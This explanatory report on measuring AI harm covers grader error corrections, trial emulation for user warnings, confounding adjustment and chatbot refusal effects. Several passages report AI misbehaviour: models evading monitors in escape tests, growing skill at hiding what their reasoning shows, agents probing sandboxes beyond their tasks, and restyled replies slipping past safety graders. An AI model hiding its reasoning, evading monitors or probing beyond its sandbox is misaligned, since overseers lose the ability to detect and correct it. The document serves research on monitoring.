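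*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds the Rogan-Gladen correction less efficient than newer estimators. Lee and colleagues still prefer it because it remains valid when the harm rate changes between the calibration set and the main sample. Suppose the human labels all date from before an update that halves the harm rate to 0.05%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 0.05%, but prediction-powered inference with λ = 0.47 gives 0.079%, because the old labels pull the estimate towards the old harm rate.

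The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how people choose which conversations to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance. A safety team that sends reviewers whatever looks suspicious that week breaks this assumption. It would need to record each conversation's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly.

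### When the update changes the grader's accuracy

The Rogan-Gladen correction's advantage depends on sensitivity and specificity staying the same, and a model update might change them. In the last row of the table, an analyst who corrects the new flag rate with the old sensitivity gets a harm rate of 0.067%. This is a spurious 33% fall in harm, larger than the spurious 16% fall in flags before the correction.

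Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw verdicts placed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same grader error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers and considerably better on Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model correctly placed Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. These graders were poor at judging correctness, so the errors would probably be smaller with a good safety grader.

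Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus one for each model, along with the difference between the models and its confidence interval. If the difference is clear, the models can't share a calibration set. Finding no clear difference is weaker evidence that they can, since on math questions the interval included zero and the shared correction still produced a confident, wrong answer.

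A reply's style can affect how safety graders label it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in different styles. People gave the rewritten replies almost exactly the same labels as the originals, but graders missed more of the harmful ones when the replies read like stories. The share missed rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's grader, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard, and barely changed for LLaMA Guard. These are older graders and the sample is small, but an update that gives a chatbot a warmer or more narrative tone could plausibly have a similar effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise found, in tests with adversarial prompts, that graders validated on one model's replies did worse on those of other models.

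The GPT-5.5 system card reports a higher estimated rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI believes that removing personal details from the conversations may create false positives, and may do so at different rates for the two models.

New kinds of failure are also easier to miss than familiar ones. OpenAI tested a monitor for its coding agents by deleting the description of one type of misbehavior at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor rated severity from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4. It still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half of them at level 3.

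The safest remedy is to collect fresh human labels for both models. False alarms are easy to measure, because reviewers only need to read flagged conversations. Missed harms are harder to measure because they are rare among unflagged conversations. Before the update in the table, only about one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is harmful, so reviewers who read 2,000 of them will find none 82% of the time. After sensitivity falls to 60%, about one in 2,500 is harmful, and reviewers who read 2,000 will still find none 45% of the time. Reading the conversations that the grader almost flagged is more efficient, but a reply whose style causes the grader to miss it may not be among them. Running the grader on replies from the new model that are known to be harmful, such as ones provoked deliberately, would at least reveal a large drop in sensitivity.

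### When the experts disagree

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability. How reliable the labels are depends on how often the raters would have agreed by chance. Two raters who each approve half of all replies at random would agree 50% of the time, but two who each approve 80% at random would agree 68% of the time. In the second case, 71% agreement would be only slightly better than chance.

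The clinicians were judging hard cases, and people would presumably disagree much less about ordinary traffic. But even rare human errors matter when the harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly label 0.5% of harmless conversations as harmful, a true rate of 0.1% would be measured as about 0.6%. Having a second reviewer check every conversation the first labels harmful removes many of these errors with little extra work. Disagreement about what counts as a good reply is harder to remove, so companies could report how the estimated effect changes under stricter and looser readings of the definition.

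### Filters that grade themselves

Companies sometimes measure harm with the same classifier that they use to prevent it. Suppose the grader from the table becomes a filter that blocks every conversation it flags. Of 1,000 harmful conversations per million, it blocks 900 and lets 100 through. Grading the remaining conversations with the same classifier finds no harm, because it misses all 100 harmful ones. If 300 of the blocked users rephrase their requests until the filter lets them through, 400 harmful conversations remain and the measured rate is still zero. Counting blocked conversations doesn't solve the problem, because that number also rises when the company makes the filter stricter.

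A separate grader helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the filter. OpenAI says its taxonomies, the written guides to good and bad replies, help it both to teach its models and to track their performance, which can cause a related problem. A model trained this way may learn to match the guide's wording without giving users better replies. Clinicians who rate replies without seeing the guide would provide a more independent check.

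### Graders and definitions that change

OpenAI warned in the same post that its prevalence estimates "may change materially" as it refines its taxonomies and methods, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed a test called MentalHealthBench that was not in the October 2025 addendum. If a company changes its grader in the same month as its model, either change can make the measured harm rate jump. The company can separate the two effects by running the old and new graders on the same conversations, if it still has the old conversations and the old grader.

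Keeping the grader fixed does not guarantee consistent measurement either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) notes that slang and coded language change quickly, partly because people try to evade moderation, so an unchanged grader can gradually lose sensitivity. The paper also tested 13 models as safety graders and found that they mostly kept applying their default definition of unsafe when given a different one. Rewriting a taxonomy may therefore change the labels less than the company intends. Checking the grader against newly human-labeled conversations every month would help detect both problems.

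### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Some graders also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which can reveal deception that doesn't show in the answer. The American Enterprise Institute reports figures from the GPT-5 system card, where such a grader flagged deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of responses from OpenAI's o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. The grader's precision was 81% and its recall 84%. If precision was the same for both models, the true rate could have stayed the same only if recall fell from 84% for o3 to about 37% for GPT-5-thinking. A drop that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the improvement.

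This kind of error may become more common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) also expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. They base this on two indirect measures that they describe as imperfect.

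If each new model reveals less in its reasoning, a grader that relies on that reasoning will catch less misbehavior each time, and harm will seem to fall. Ignoring the reasoning also loses information, because OpenAI found monitors substantially more informative when they could read it than when they saw only actions and final answers. A company could grade the reasoning and the actions separately and publish both rates. If only the rate based on reasoning falls, a likely explanation is that the grader is missing more misbehavior. If both fall, the improvement is more credible but not certain, because in AISI's tests, recent models told to escape a simulated sandbox got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did.

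## How is an observational study designed to imitate a trial?

Many comparisons of warned and unwarned users are flawed before the statistical analysis begins, because the analyst chose the wrong users or started follow-up at the wrong time. A randomized trial's protocol specifies both. In target trial emulation, the analyst writes the protocol of the trial that would answer the question, then copies each part as closely as the existing data allow. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) lists seven parts: eligibility criteria, the strategies compared, assignment, the follow-up period, the outcome, the causal contrast (which effect to estimate) and the analysis plan.

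Medical researchers now use the method widely. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 21-item checklist called TARGET. Researchers who follow it describe each part of the target trial alongside its emulation, and state the assumptions under which the data identify the effect. The journal *PLOS Medicine* asks researchers submitting new studies of this kind to use the checklist (Lumbard, 2025, *Raising the bar for causal inference*). Design errors are common enough to justify the effort. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias caused by bad timing.

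### An account warning as a trial and in the logs

Suppose a company wants to know whether warning users prevents severe violations, such as seeking help with an attack. A classifier flags suspicious conversations, and a second flag within 30 days puts the account in a review queue. Reviewers then have seven days to show the user a warning. They don't warn everyone, partly because some flags look like false alarms and partly because they run out of time. The table compares the trial the company would ideally run with the closest approximation its logs allow.

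| Part of the protocol | Ideal trial | Emulation in logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Accounts at least 60 days old, with no earlier warning, that have just received a second flag in 30 days | The same, judged only from what the log contained at the second flag |
| Strategies | Show a warning within seven days, or show none for 12 weeks; bans continue as usual under both | The same, based on the time at which the warning appeared on the user's screen |
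| Assignment | A coin flip at the second flag | Reviewers chose; the analyst adjusts for recorded features that affected both their choice and later violations |
| Follow-up | From the second flag until the first severe violation, departure from the study or the end of week 12 | The same; accounts that opt out of logging leave the study that day |
| Outcome | A severe violation within 12 weeks, confirmed by graders who don't know which users got a warning | The same, if graders check both groups' conversations equally thoroughly |
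| Causal contrast | The effect of being assigned a warning, and the effect of following the assigned strategy | Only the effect of following the strategy, because of the seven-day delay |
| Assumptions | For the effect of assignment, that departures from the study don't distort the comparison | Also that the log contains every important confounder and that every kind of account had some chance of each strategy |
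| Analysis | Compare the two groups' 12-week risks | Clone, censor and weight the records, then compare the 12-week risks |

To write the table, the analyst has to make decisions that could otherwise be left vague. For example, if the company bans a user for spam in week 3, that user can no longer commit a severe violation from that account. Statisticians call the ban a competing event. The analyst could count the user as having no violation or try to estimate what would have happened without the ban, and these are different estimands.

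The outcome row also raises a measurement problem. If reviewers watch warned accounts more closely, they will find more violations there even if the warning has no effect on behavior. Hernán and Robins give a similar example, in which doctors may look for breast cancer more often in women who take hormones. Running the same grader over every account's conversations avoids this problem.

Users who are flagged many times can qualify for the study more than once. The analyst can use only the first occasion, or treat every occasion as the start of a new small trial. Under the second approach, a user whom reviewers did not warn in March but did warn in May would appear in the unwarned group of one trial and the warned group of another. This approach uses more data, but the confidence intervals have to account for the same person appearing repeatedly.

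A real trial can help researchers choose how long to follow users. *Short of Suspension* (2021), a preregistered experiment on Twitter, found that warning users about possible suspension reduced hateful language in the short term. According to CSMaP's *Warnings may reduce hate speech on Twitter, new study finds* (2021), the researchers divided about 4,300 followers of suspended accounts into a control group and six groups that each received a different warning. Salon's *Researchers have found a simple way to reduce online hate speech* (2021) reported that a month later, the warned users were posting hate speech at about their old rate. A study that stopped before then would have missed the return to the old rate. The experiment is only a partial guide for a chatbot company, because the researchers sent the warnings themselves and told people about somebody else's suspension.

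### When the clock starts

In a trial, a user becomes eligible, receives an assignment and enters follow-up at almost the same moment, called time zero. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) explains how observational studies become biased when these events happen at different times, even if the data contain every confounder.

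A study can introduce bias by starting follow-up too long after the intervention. Suppose an analyst tracks accounts from January 1 and compares those that already had a warning with those that had none. Warned users who soon offended again may already have lost their accounts, so the warned users who remain look unusually well behaved. Requiring accounts to be active at the end of the study causes a similar problem, because the warning may have affected who stayed.

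Starting follow-up too early is also a mistake. If eligibility requires two flags but the analyst counts violations from the first, anyone who had an account-ending violation between the two never qualified, so nobody in the study can have had one in that period.

The best-known timing error is immortal time bias, which occurs when the analyst sorts users into groups by what happened to them after time zero. Suppose 10,000 users each face a 5% risk of a severe event every week, and follow-up for each user ends at the first event. After week 5, about 7,738 users are still event-free. The company warns half of them, and the warning does nothing. By week 10, the groups look like this:

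| Group | Users | Users with an event | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned after week 5 | 3,869 | 875 | 22.6% |
| Never warned | 6,131 | 3,137 | 51.2% |
| Never warned and event-free after week 5 | 3,869 | 875 | 22.6% |

The warning appears to cut the risk by more than half, even though it has no effect. Users received it only if they had gone five weeks without an event, so all 2,262 early events fall in the never-warned group. The difference disappears when follow-up starts at week 5 for both groups and includes only users who were event-free at that point.

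Calculating weekly rates removes the bias only if the analyst also classifies the weeks before each warning correctly. The warned users contributed 19,345 event-free user-weeks before their warnings. Counting these as warned time gives 2.4 events per 100 user-weeks for the warned users and 7.2 for the never-warned. Discarding them raises the warned rate to its true value of 5 but leaves the other at 7.2. Only counting them as unwarned time, which they were, brings both rates to 5. *A structural description of biases that generate immortal time* (2024) attributes the bias to selection or misclassification rather than to the immortal time itself.

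The error can change a study's conclusion. Hansford and colleagues describe a study that analyzed a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in several ways. A naive analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning that treated patients died at roughly half the rate of the others. An analysis that copied the design of a trial gave 1.12 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the result of the actual trial.

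### Being assigned a warning and actually getting one

The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned a strategy, whatever happens afterwards. The per-protocol effect is the effect of following the strategy as the protocol describes. They differ when people don't do, or don't get, what the protocol specifies.

Suppose a company emails its warnings. Seeing the warning would cut any user's risk of a severe violation from 20% to 10%, but 40% of users never open the email. The risk among everyone assigned a warning is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%. The intention-to-treat effect, which measures what the email program achieves, is therefore a fall of six percentage points. The per-protocol effect is a fall of ten points and is relevant to a company considering a pop-up that users can't miss.

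Comparing users who opened the email with those who didn't can give a misleading estimate of the per-protocol effect, because people who ignore the company's emails may also have stopped using the chatbot and so have few chances to commit a violation. Hernán and Robins say that estimating a per-protocol effect requires adjusting for whatever affects both adherence and the outcome, even in a randomized trial. The adjustment is harder if the strategy is to warn users after every flagged conversation, because earlier warnings affect later flags.

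Because of the seven-day delay in the account-warning study, the record of a user who hasn't yet received a warning on day three fits both strategies. If she commits a severe violation that day, assigning her to the unwarned group would bring back immortal time bias. Cloning, censoring and weighting address this bias.

In a hypothetical example, 1,050 users qualify, and 50 of them commit a severe violation in the first week, before reviewers reach them. Of the remaining 1,000, 200 are high-risk and 800 are low-risk. Over the next 11 weeks, 40% of the high-risk users and 5% of the low-risk users commit a severe violation. On day seven, reviewers warn 150 of the high-risk users and 200 of the low-risk ones. The warning again has no effect. In a naive comparison, 20% of the warned users (70 of 350) and 14.3% of the rest (100 of 700, including the 50 early violators) commit severe violations,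 so the warning looks harmful.

The analyst first makes two copies, called clones, of every user's record and assigns one to each strategy. The 50 early violations now count under both strategies. When a clone's record no longer fits its strategy, the analyst censors the clone, which means they stop following it. On day seven, the warning strategy loses the clones of the 650 users who got no warning, and the no-warning strategy loses the clones of the 350 who got one.

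Without weights, the estimated 12-week risks are now 23.8% with a warning and 12.1% without. The gap has grown because immortal time had made the warning look better, which partly hid the effect of the reviewers' preference for warning high-risk users.

Weighting corrects for that preference by counting each remaining clone more heavily, so that it also represents similar clones that the analyst censored. Reviewers warned 150 of the 200 high-risk users, so each warned high-risk user counts as 200/150, or 1.33 people. They warned 200 of the 800 low-risk users, so each warned low-risk user counts as 800/200, or four people. After weighting, the 60 violations by warned high-risk users become 80 and the ten by warned low-risk users become 40, for a total of 120. The same procedure gives 120 under the no-warning strategy. Adding the 50 early violations gives 170 out of 1,050, or 16.2%, under both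 strategies, which correctly shows no effect. With many recorded features instead of two risk groups, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities behind these weights with a statistical model.

With cloning, the analysis can't estimate an intention-to-treat effect, because both strategies start with identical sets of people. The company could avoid cloning if its software recorded the time of every decision, including decisions not to warn. Follow-up could then start at the decision for both groups. Logs often record only the actions taken, and Hernán and Robins point out that specifying the target trial helps researchers argue for recording what is missing.

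### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known use of this approach concerns hormone therapy after menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts that a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies linked combined estrogen and progestin therapy to a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial with more than 16,000 women, found that the therapy increased the risk, with a hazard ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63).

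Confounding was an obvious possible explanation, since women who chose the therapy might have been healthier to begin with. But some of the observational studies also had a design flaw. Hansford and colleagues explain that an earlier analysis of the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed American nurses since 1976, compared women who were already taking hormones with women who were not. If the therapy causes heart disease soon after women start it, many of the most vulnerable women will have fallen ill or stopped taking it before the comparison begins, so the current users are the women who tolerated it.

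*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed the nurses' data as a sequence of trials, each comparing women who started the therapy with eligible women who didn't. The apparent protection largely disappeared. The hazard ratio was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up, or 1.61 and 0.98 after adjustment for women who later stopped or started the therapy.

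Hansford and colleagues describe the reanalysis as finding an increase in risk similar to the trial's, but this fits only the first two years, and even then the confidence interval (0.92 to 2.20) was compatible with no increase. The reanalysis attributes most of the remaining difference from the trial to how long the women had been past menopause and how long the studies followed them. The researchers also knew the trial's result beforehand, which makes the agreement less impressive than a correct prediction would have been.

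A chatbot company could make the same mistake with a cautious mode that users can switch on. Users who found the mode upsetting would have turned it off within days, so studying only those who still have it on would make it look better than it is. It is fairer to compare users who have just switched it on with similar users who haven't. Hernán and Robins also suggest emulating the reverse trial, which here would compare users who turn the mode off with users who keep it on. If both starting and stopping appeared to reduce harm, at least one of the comparisons would probably be unfair.

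### Agents that open files they don't need

Epidemiologists have begun to study AI agents in a similar way. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) followed 200 agents built on nine models through the same 18 data-analysis tasks, for 3,600 tasks in all. Each agent worked in a sandbox and was told which files in its folder the task required. In 23% of tasks, the agent opened a file in the folder that the task didn't require, which the study counted as curiosity. In 18% of tasks, the agent went beyond the assignment, for example by searching the system, opening something outside the folder or trying something the sandbox blocked. The study counted this as probing.

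An agent that had been curious earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of probing later (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), compared with an agent that had never been curious. If the chance of probing is 15% without earlier curiosity, this corresponds to about 26% with it. The estimate adjusts for the underlying model, the task and how many commands the agent had issued. Jiang and Colditz avoided immortal time bias by counting curiosity only if it came before the probing. They calculate that if the association is causal, preventing curiosity could prevent 25% of probing (5 to 38%), and they suggest limiting which files an agent can open.

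The study doesn't show that limiting file access would have this effect. If an agent opens an unneeded file, finds the address of another folder in it and goes to look there, locking the file would interrupt that sequence. But a failed command may make an agent look around for help, first opening extra files and then searching the system. Locking the files wouldn't fix the failed command that caused both. Adjusting for the model and the task doesn't rule this out, because two agents built on the same model can run into different errors on the same task.

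Locking files might even increase measured probing, because the study's definition of probing includes trying to open a blocked file. An agent that can't open the unneeded files may also still be interested in them. Deleting the files, locking them, telling agents to leave them alone and training a less exploratory model are four different interventions, and the 25% figure isn't an estimate of the effect of any one of them.

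In health research, too, an exposure that people happen to have differs from an intervention that somebody carries out. *Physical activity across midlife and health-related quality of life in Australian women* describes a target trial with a control group of women "caused to not meet physical activity guidelines". Injury, long working hours or a ban on exercise could each cause women to miss the guidelines, and each would probably affect quality of life differently.

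Instructions to an AI system can also change more than they are meant to. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that in experiments on people simulated by language models, an intervention can shift the simulated people's other traits, so the groups differ in more than the intervention. Similarly, telling an agent not to be curious might make it less thorough, and that alone could reduce probing.

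Changes in the agents' behavior over the course of the tasks are weak evidence against a large causal effect of curiosity on probing. Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the remaining 12, while probing stayed at 17 to 19%. If curiosity caused a quarter of the probing, probing should have fallen by roughly two percentage points, other things being equal. But every agent did the tasks in the same order, so the later tasks may have offered more opportunities to probe.

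Jiang and Colditz say that their preventable fraction is not a demonstrated effect of an intervention. They compare curiosity to smoking, which researchers could not ethically assign, and argue that an agent told to be curious shows obedience, not curiosity. This is a fair reason to observe curiosity as it arises, but it doesn't apply to file access, which is what a company would change. Researchers could rerun the same tasks with the unneeded files locked for a random half of the agents, and count successful probing separately from blocked attempts.

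### Hidden confounding in a well-designed emulation

Aligning eligibility, assignment and time zero would prevent every timing error described above, but the people who got the intervention can still differ greatly from those who didn't. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* says that with an explicit emulation, the only unavoidable difference from the target trial is whether people are treated at random or by someone's choice.

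In the cloning example, weighting worked because the log recorded who was high-risk. If reviewers had instead judged risk from the tone of the messages and written nothing down, the protocol, clones and censoring would have been the same, but the analyst would have had no basis for assigning different weights. The estimated risks would have remained at 23.8% and 12.1%, and a useless warning would have appeared to nearly double severe violations. More data would have made these estimates more precise without removing the bias.

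Some epidemiologists therefore worry that the method's name overstates what it can do. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, says the method exposes avoidable design flaws but objects that "emulation" suggests a closer resemblance to a trial than observational data can achieve. The TARGET checklist partly addresses this by advising researchers not to call their studies "emulated trials". Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, argues that other observational designs may be more valid where confounding is intractable.

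A company can make confounding easier to handle by asking reviewers to record their reasons for each decision before they know what the user does next. It can also compare two kinds of warning, such as mild and stern, instead of comparing a warning with no warning. Hernán and Robins note that confounding may be especially serious when the alternative is no treatment. Reviewers were worried enough to warn both groups of users, although they may have saved the stern warning for the users who worried them most.

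## Can adjusting for logged differences remove confounding?

Adjustment can remove confounding caused by recorded features if similar cases sometimes got the intervention and sometimes didn't. It can't correct for differences that weren't logged. In chatbot logs, most of the useful information is in the conversation text, and analysts lose some of it when they turn the text into numbers.

### Four ways to adjust

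As before, L is a conversation's recorded features, A = 1 means the conversation got the intervention, and Y = 1 means harm occurred.

**Matching** pairs each case that got the intervention with a similar case that didn't, and averages the differences:

effect on the treated = average of (Y of treated case − Y of its match)

Using the earlier routing table, an analyst would match each conversation the safer model handled with one from the same risk group that the default model handled. The safer model handled 80,000 risky conversations and the default model only 10,000, so the analyst would use each of the 10,000 about eight times. Matching gives the same effect on the treated as before, a fall of 1.61 percentage points.

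Close matches become rare as the number of features grows. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that if cases have p independent, normally distributed features with variance one, the squared distance between two random cases averages 2p. A common solution is to match on the propensity score, e(L) = P(A = 1 | L), the probability that a case with features L gets the intervention. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if adjusting for everything in L removes the confounding, adjusting for this single number does too.

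**Outcome regression** predicts the harm rate from the features, once with the intervention, m₁(L), and once without it, m₀(L):

average effect = average of [m₁(L) − m₀(L)] over all cases

Standardization, which gave 1.38% and 2.31% for the routing table, is the simplest form of adjustment. With more features, the analyst needs a statistical model, which may predict badly for kinds of cases that rarely got the intervention.

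**Inverse propensity weighting**, which the cloning example used, models who gets the intervention instead of who comes to harm. Each case's weight is one divided by its probability of getting the treatment it got:

harm rate if all got the intervention = average of A × Y / e(L)

harm rate if none did = average of (1 − A) × Y / (1 − e(L))

In the routing table, the safer model handled 20,000 of the 110,000 ordinary conversations, so each of those counts as 110,000/20,000, or 5.5 conversations. The other weights follow in the same way:

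| | Share of the risk group it handled | Weight | Harmful conversations | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer model, ordinary | 18.2% | 5.5 | 10 | 55 |
| Safer model, risky | 88.9% | 1.125 | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| Default model, ordinary | 81.8% | 1.22 | 90 | 110 |
| Default model, risky | 11.1% | 9 | 500 | 4,500 |

Dividing by all 200,000 conversations gives 2,755/200,000 = 1.38% for the safer model and 4,610/200,000 = 2.31% for the default model, the same rates as standardization gives.

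Large weights make the estimate unstable. If the router had sent only 100 of the 90,000 risky conversations to the default model, each would count as 900. One more harmful conversation among them would raise the default model's estimated harm rate by 0.45 percentage points.

**Doubly robust estimation** combines the two models. It starts from the regression's predictions and uses weighting to correct their average error:

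harm rate if all got the intervention = average of [m₁(L) + A × (Y − m₁(L)) / e(L)]

The estimate for the case without the intervention has the same form. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct. Suppose the outcome model for the safer AI model ignores risk and predicts 2.41% harm for every conversation. With the correct propensities, the weighted errors average −1.03 percentage points, which corrects the estimate to 1.38%. If the propensity model ignores risk but the outcome model is correct, the estimate is also 1.38%. If both ignore risk, the estimate is the raw 2.41%.

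Combining two wrong models can produce more bias than using one of them. In a simulation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* where both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimator had twice the bias of outcome regression. The book calls the estimator "doubly fragile" in this situation.

### Turning conversations into numbers

Two users rarely type the same message, so analysts usually can't match on raw text. Instead, they often use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. They may add a risk score from a moderation classifier.

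Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, point out that an embedding used for adjustment needs to preserve only the aspects of the text that predict both the intervention and the outcome. They trained embeddings to keep those aspects, which improved the estimates on semi-synthetic data that combine real text with simulated outcomes. This tests how well an embedding captures confounders that are in the text. The method also assumes that the text contains all the confounders, which this test can't check. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of such methods, says that evaluating causal estimates is an unsolved problem in general and that text makes it harder.

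Analysts more often use an embedding trained for another purpose, such as search. According to *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), such an embedding can serve as a control only if it has at least as many dimensions as the summary of the text that drives the confounding, and recovers that summary. An embedding that mostly reflects a conversation's topic could have a thousand dimensions and still not capture how hostile the user is.

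Even an embedding that contains the right information can be hard to use. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025) cites a standard result that, without stronger assumptions, the worst-case error in learning a function of d features shrinks only as n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of cases. With 1,024 features, a million times as much data would reduce this error by 1.3%. Texts usually vary in far fewer ways than their embeddings have dimensions, and the paper shows that neural networks can take advantage of this. It argues that methods based on decision trees are less suitable because they split the data on one coordinate at a time, and the individual coordinates of an embedding have no fixed meaning.

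Embeddings and risk scores can miss details that matter for safety. A user skilled at evading filters may add a short phrase that barely changes the embedding but makes the model much more likely to comply. Distress may show only in how a message differs from the person's usual style. Intent may not show at all, since a worried parent and a person planning self-harm can ask the same question about a medicine.

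These omissions bias the estimate only if the missing trait also affects who gets the intervention. A human reviewer may act on something that the log doesn't record, as in the earlier warning examples, but a model that receives only the current prompt can't respond to an intent that the prompt doesn't express. Jin and Syrgkanis consider it natural to assume that missing traits don't affect the intervention when a model answers a single request and keeps no information about the user, but say that this assumption generally fails over repeated exchanges. Fresh and Shin likewise show that comparing messages after the same conversation history still leaves bias if the history doesn't fully capture user traits that affect both the next message and the outcome. Some methods use proxies for such traits, but these methods require further assumptions.

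### Chance refusals

Kireyev's study of refusals relies on variation that users don't control. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo received the same word-for-word request ten times, for a story in which a cartoon character hypnotizes her cousin. It refused nine times and answered once. If chance alone determines which of these conversations get a refusal, comparing what the users do next is like analyzing a small randomized trial.

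The study covers 354,127 conversations with 15 models, drawn from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two datasets that researchers collected by offering free access to chatbots. A language model labeled each first reply as a refusal or not. The outcome was whether the user sent another message in the same conversation. Kireyev analyzed only first messages with a moderation score above 0.01, and adjusted for that score and a 1,024-dimensional embedding of the message. Kireyev estimated the effect of refusal on the conversations in which the model refused, known as the effect on the treated.

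Counting separately the four models that appear in two datasets each, there are 19 model-dataset combinations, and 13 of them met the study's criteria for a precise estimate. The table compares matching on the risk score alone with doubly robust estimates that also use the embedding. A negative number means refusals made users less likely to write again.

| Model | Matching on risk score only (points) | Doubly robust estimate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
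|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −14.7 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | −15.3 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | −32.8 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | −18.9 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −19.2 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, risky sample | −6.4 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
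| GPT-4o mini, risky sample | −14.1 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | −16.0 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, general traffic | −13.1 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, risky sample | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky sample | +6.1 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The seven losses whose intervals exclude zero range from 2.9 to 17.4 points. Adjustment greatly changed some estimates. Users of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, were 21 points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted estimate is about 3 points. People who sent risky prompts received most of the refusals, and they tended to stop after one reply whether or not it was a refusal. The risk score alone removes little of this confounding because it doesn't reflect what the prompt asks for. For example,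 a request for Python code to destroy the world and an exam question about a facial nerve had about the same score.

Across the three GPT-4 versions in the table, the negative effect of refusals seems to shrink over time, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the trend could be chance. The intervals are wide partly because the same people appear many times. In the largest dataset, 93% of conversations came from IP addresses that appeared more than once.

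GPT-3.5 Turbo has the only sizable positive estimate, which Kireyev attributes to users who retried the refused request. After a refusal, 41% of the messages to this model were empty, compared with at most 5.5% elsewhere. An empty message prompts the model to reply again, and it often produced what it had refused. Of the non-empty messages after a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the request, but this doesn't distinguish the model's users, since the share was the same across all 13 combinations. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different users, the estimate fell from +7.0 to +1.9 points, with an interval that included zero.

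### Is the refusal really random?

The design is convincing for identical prompts, as long as the model and its settings are the same. WildChat recorded both, and they were almost constant within each dataset. The refusal rate of the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8% to 25% over four months, but adjusting for the date changed the estimates by at most 0.13 points. LMSYS-Chat-1M let users change how random the replies were and didn't record their choices, so a hidden difference between users could affect the estimates.

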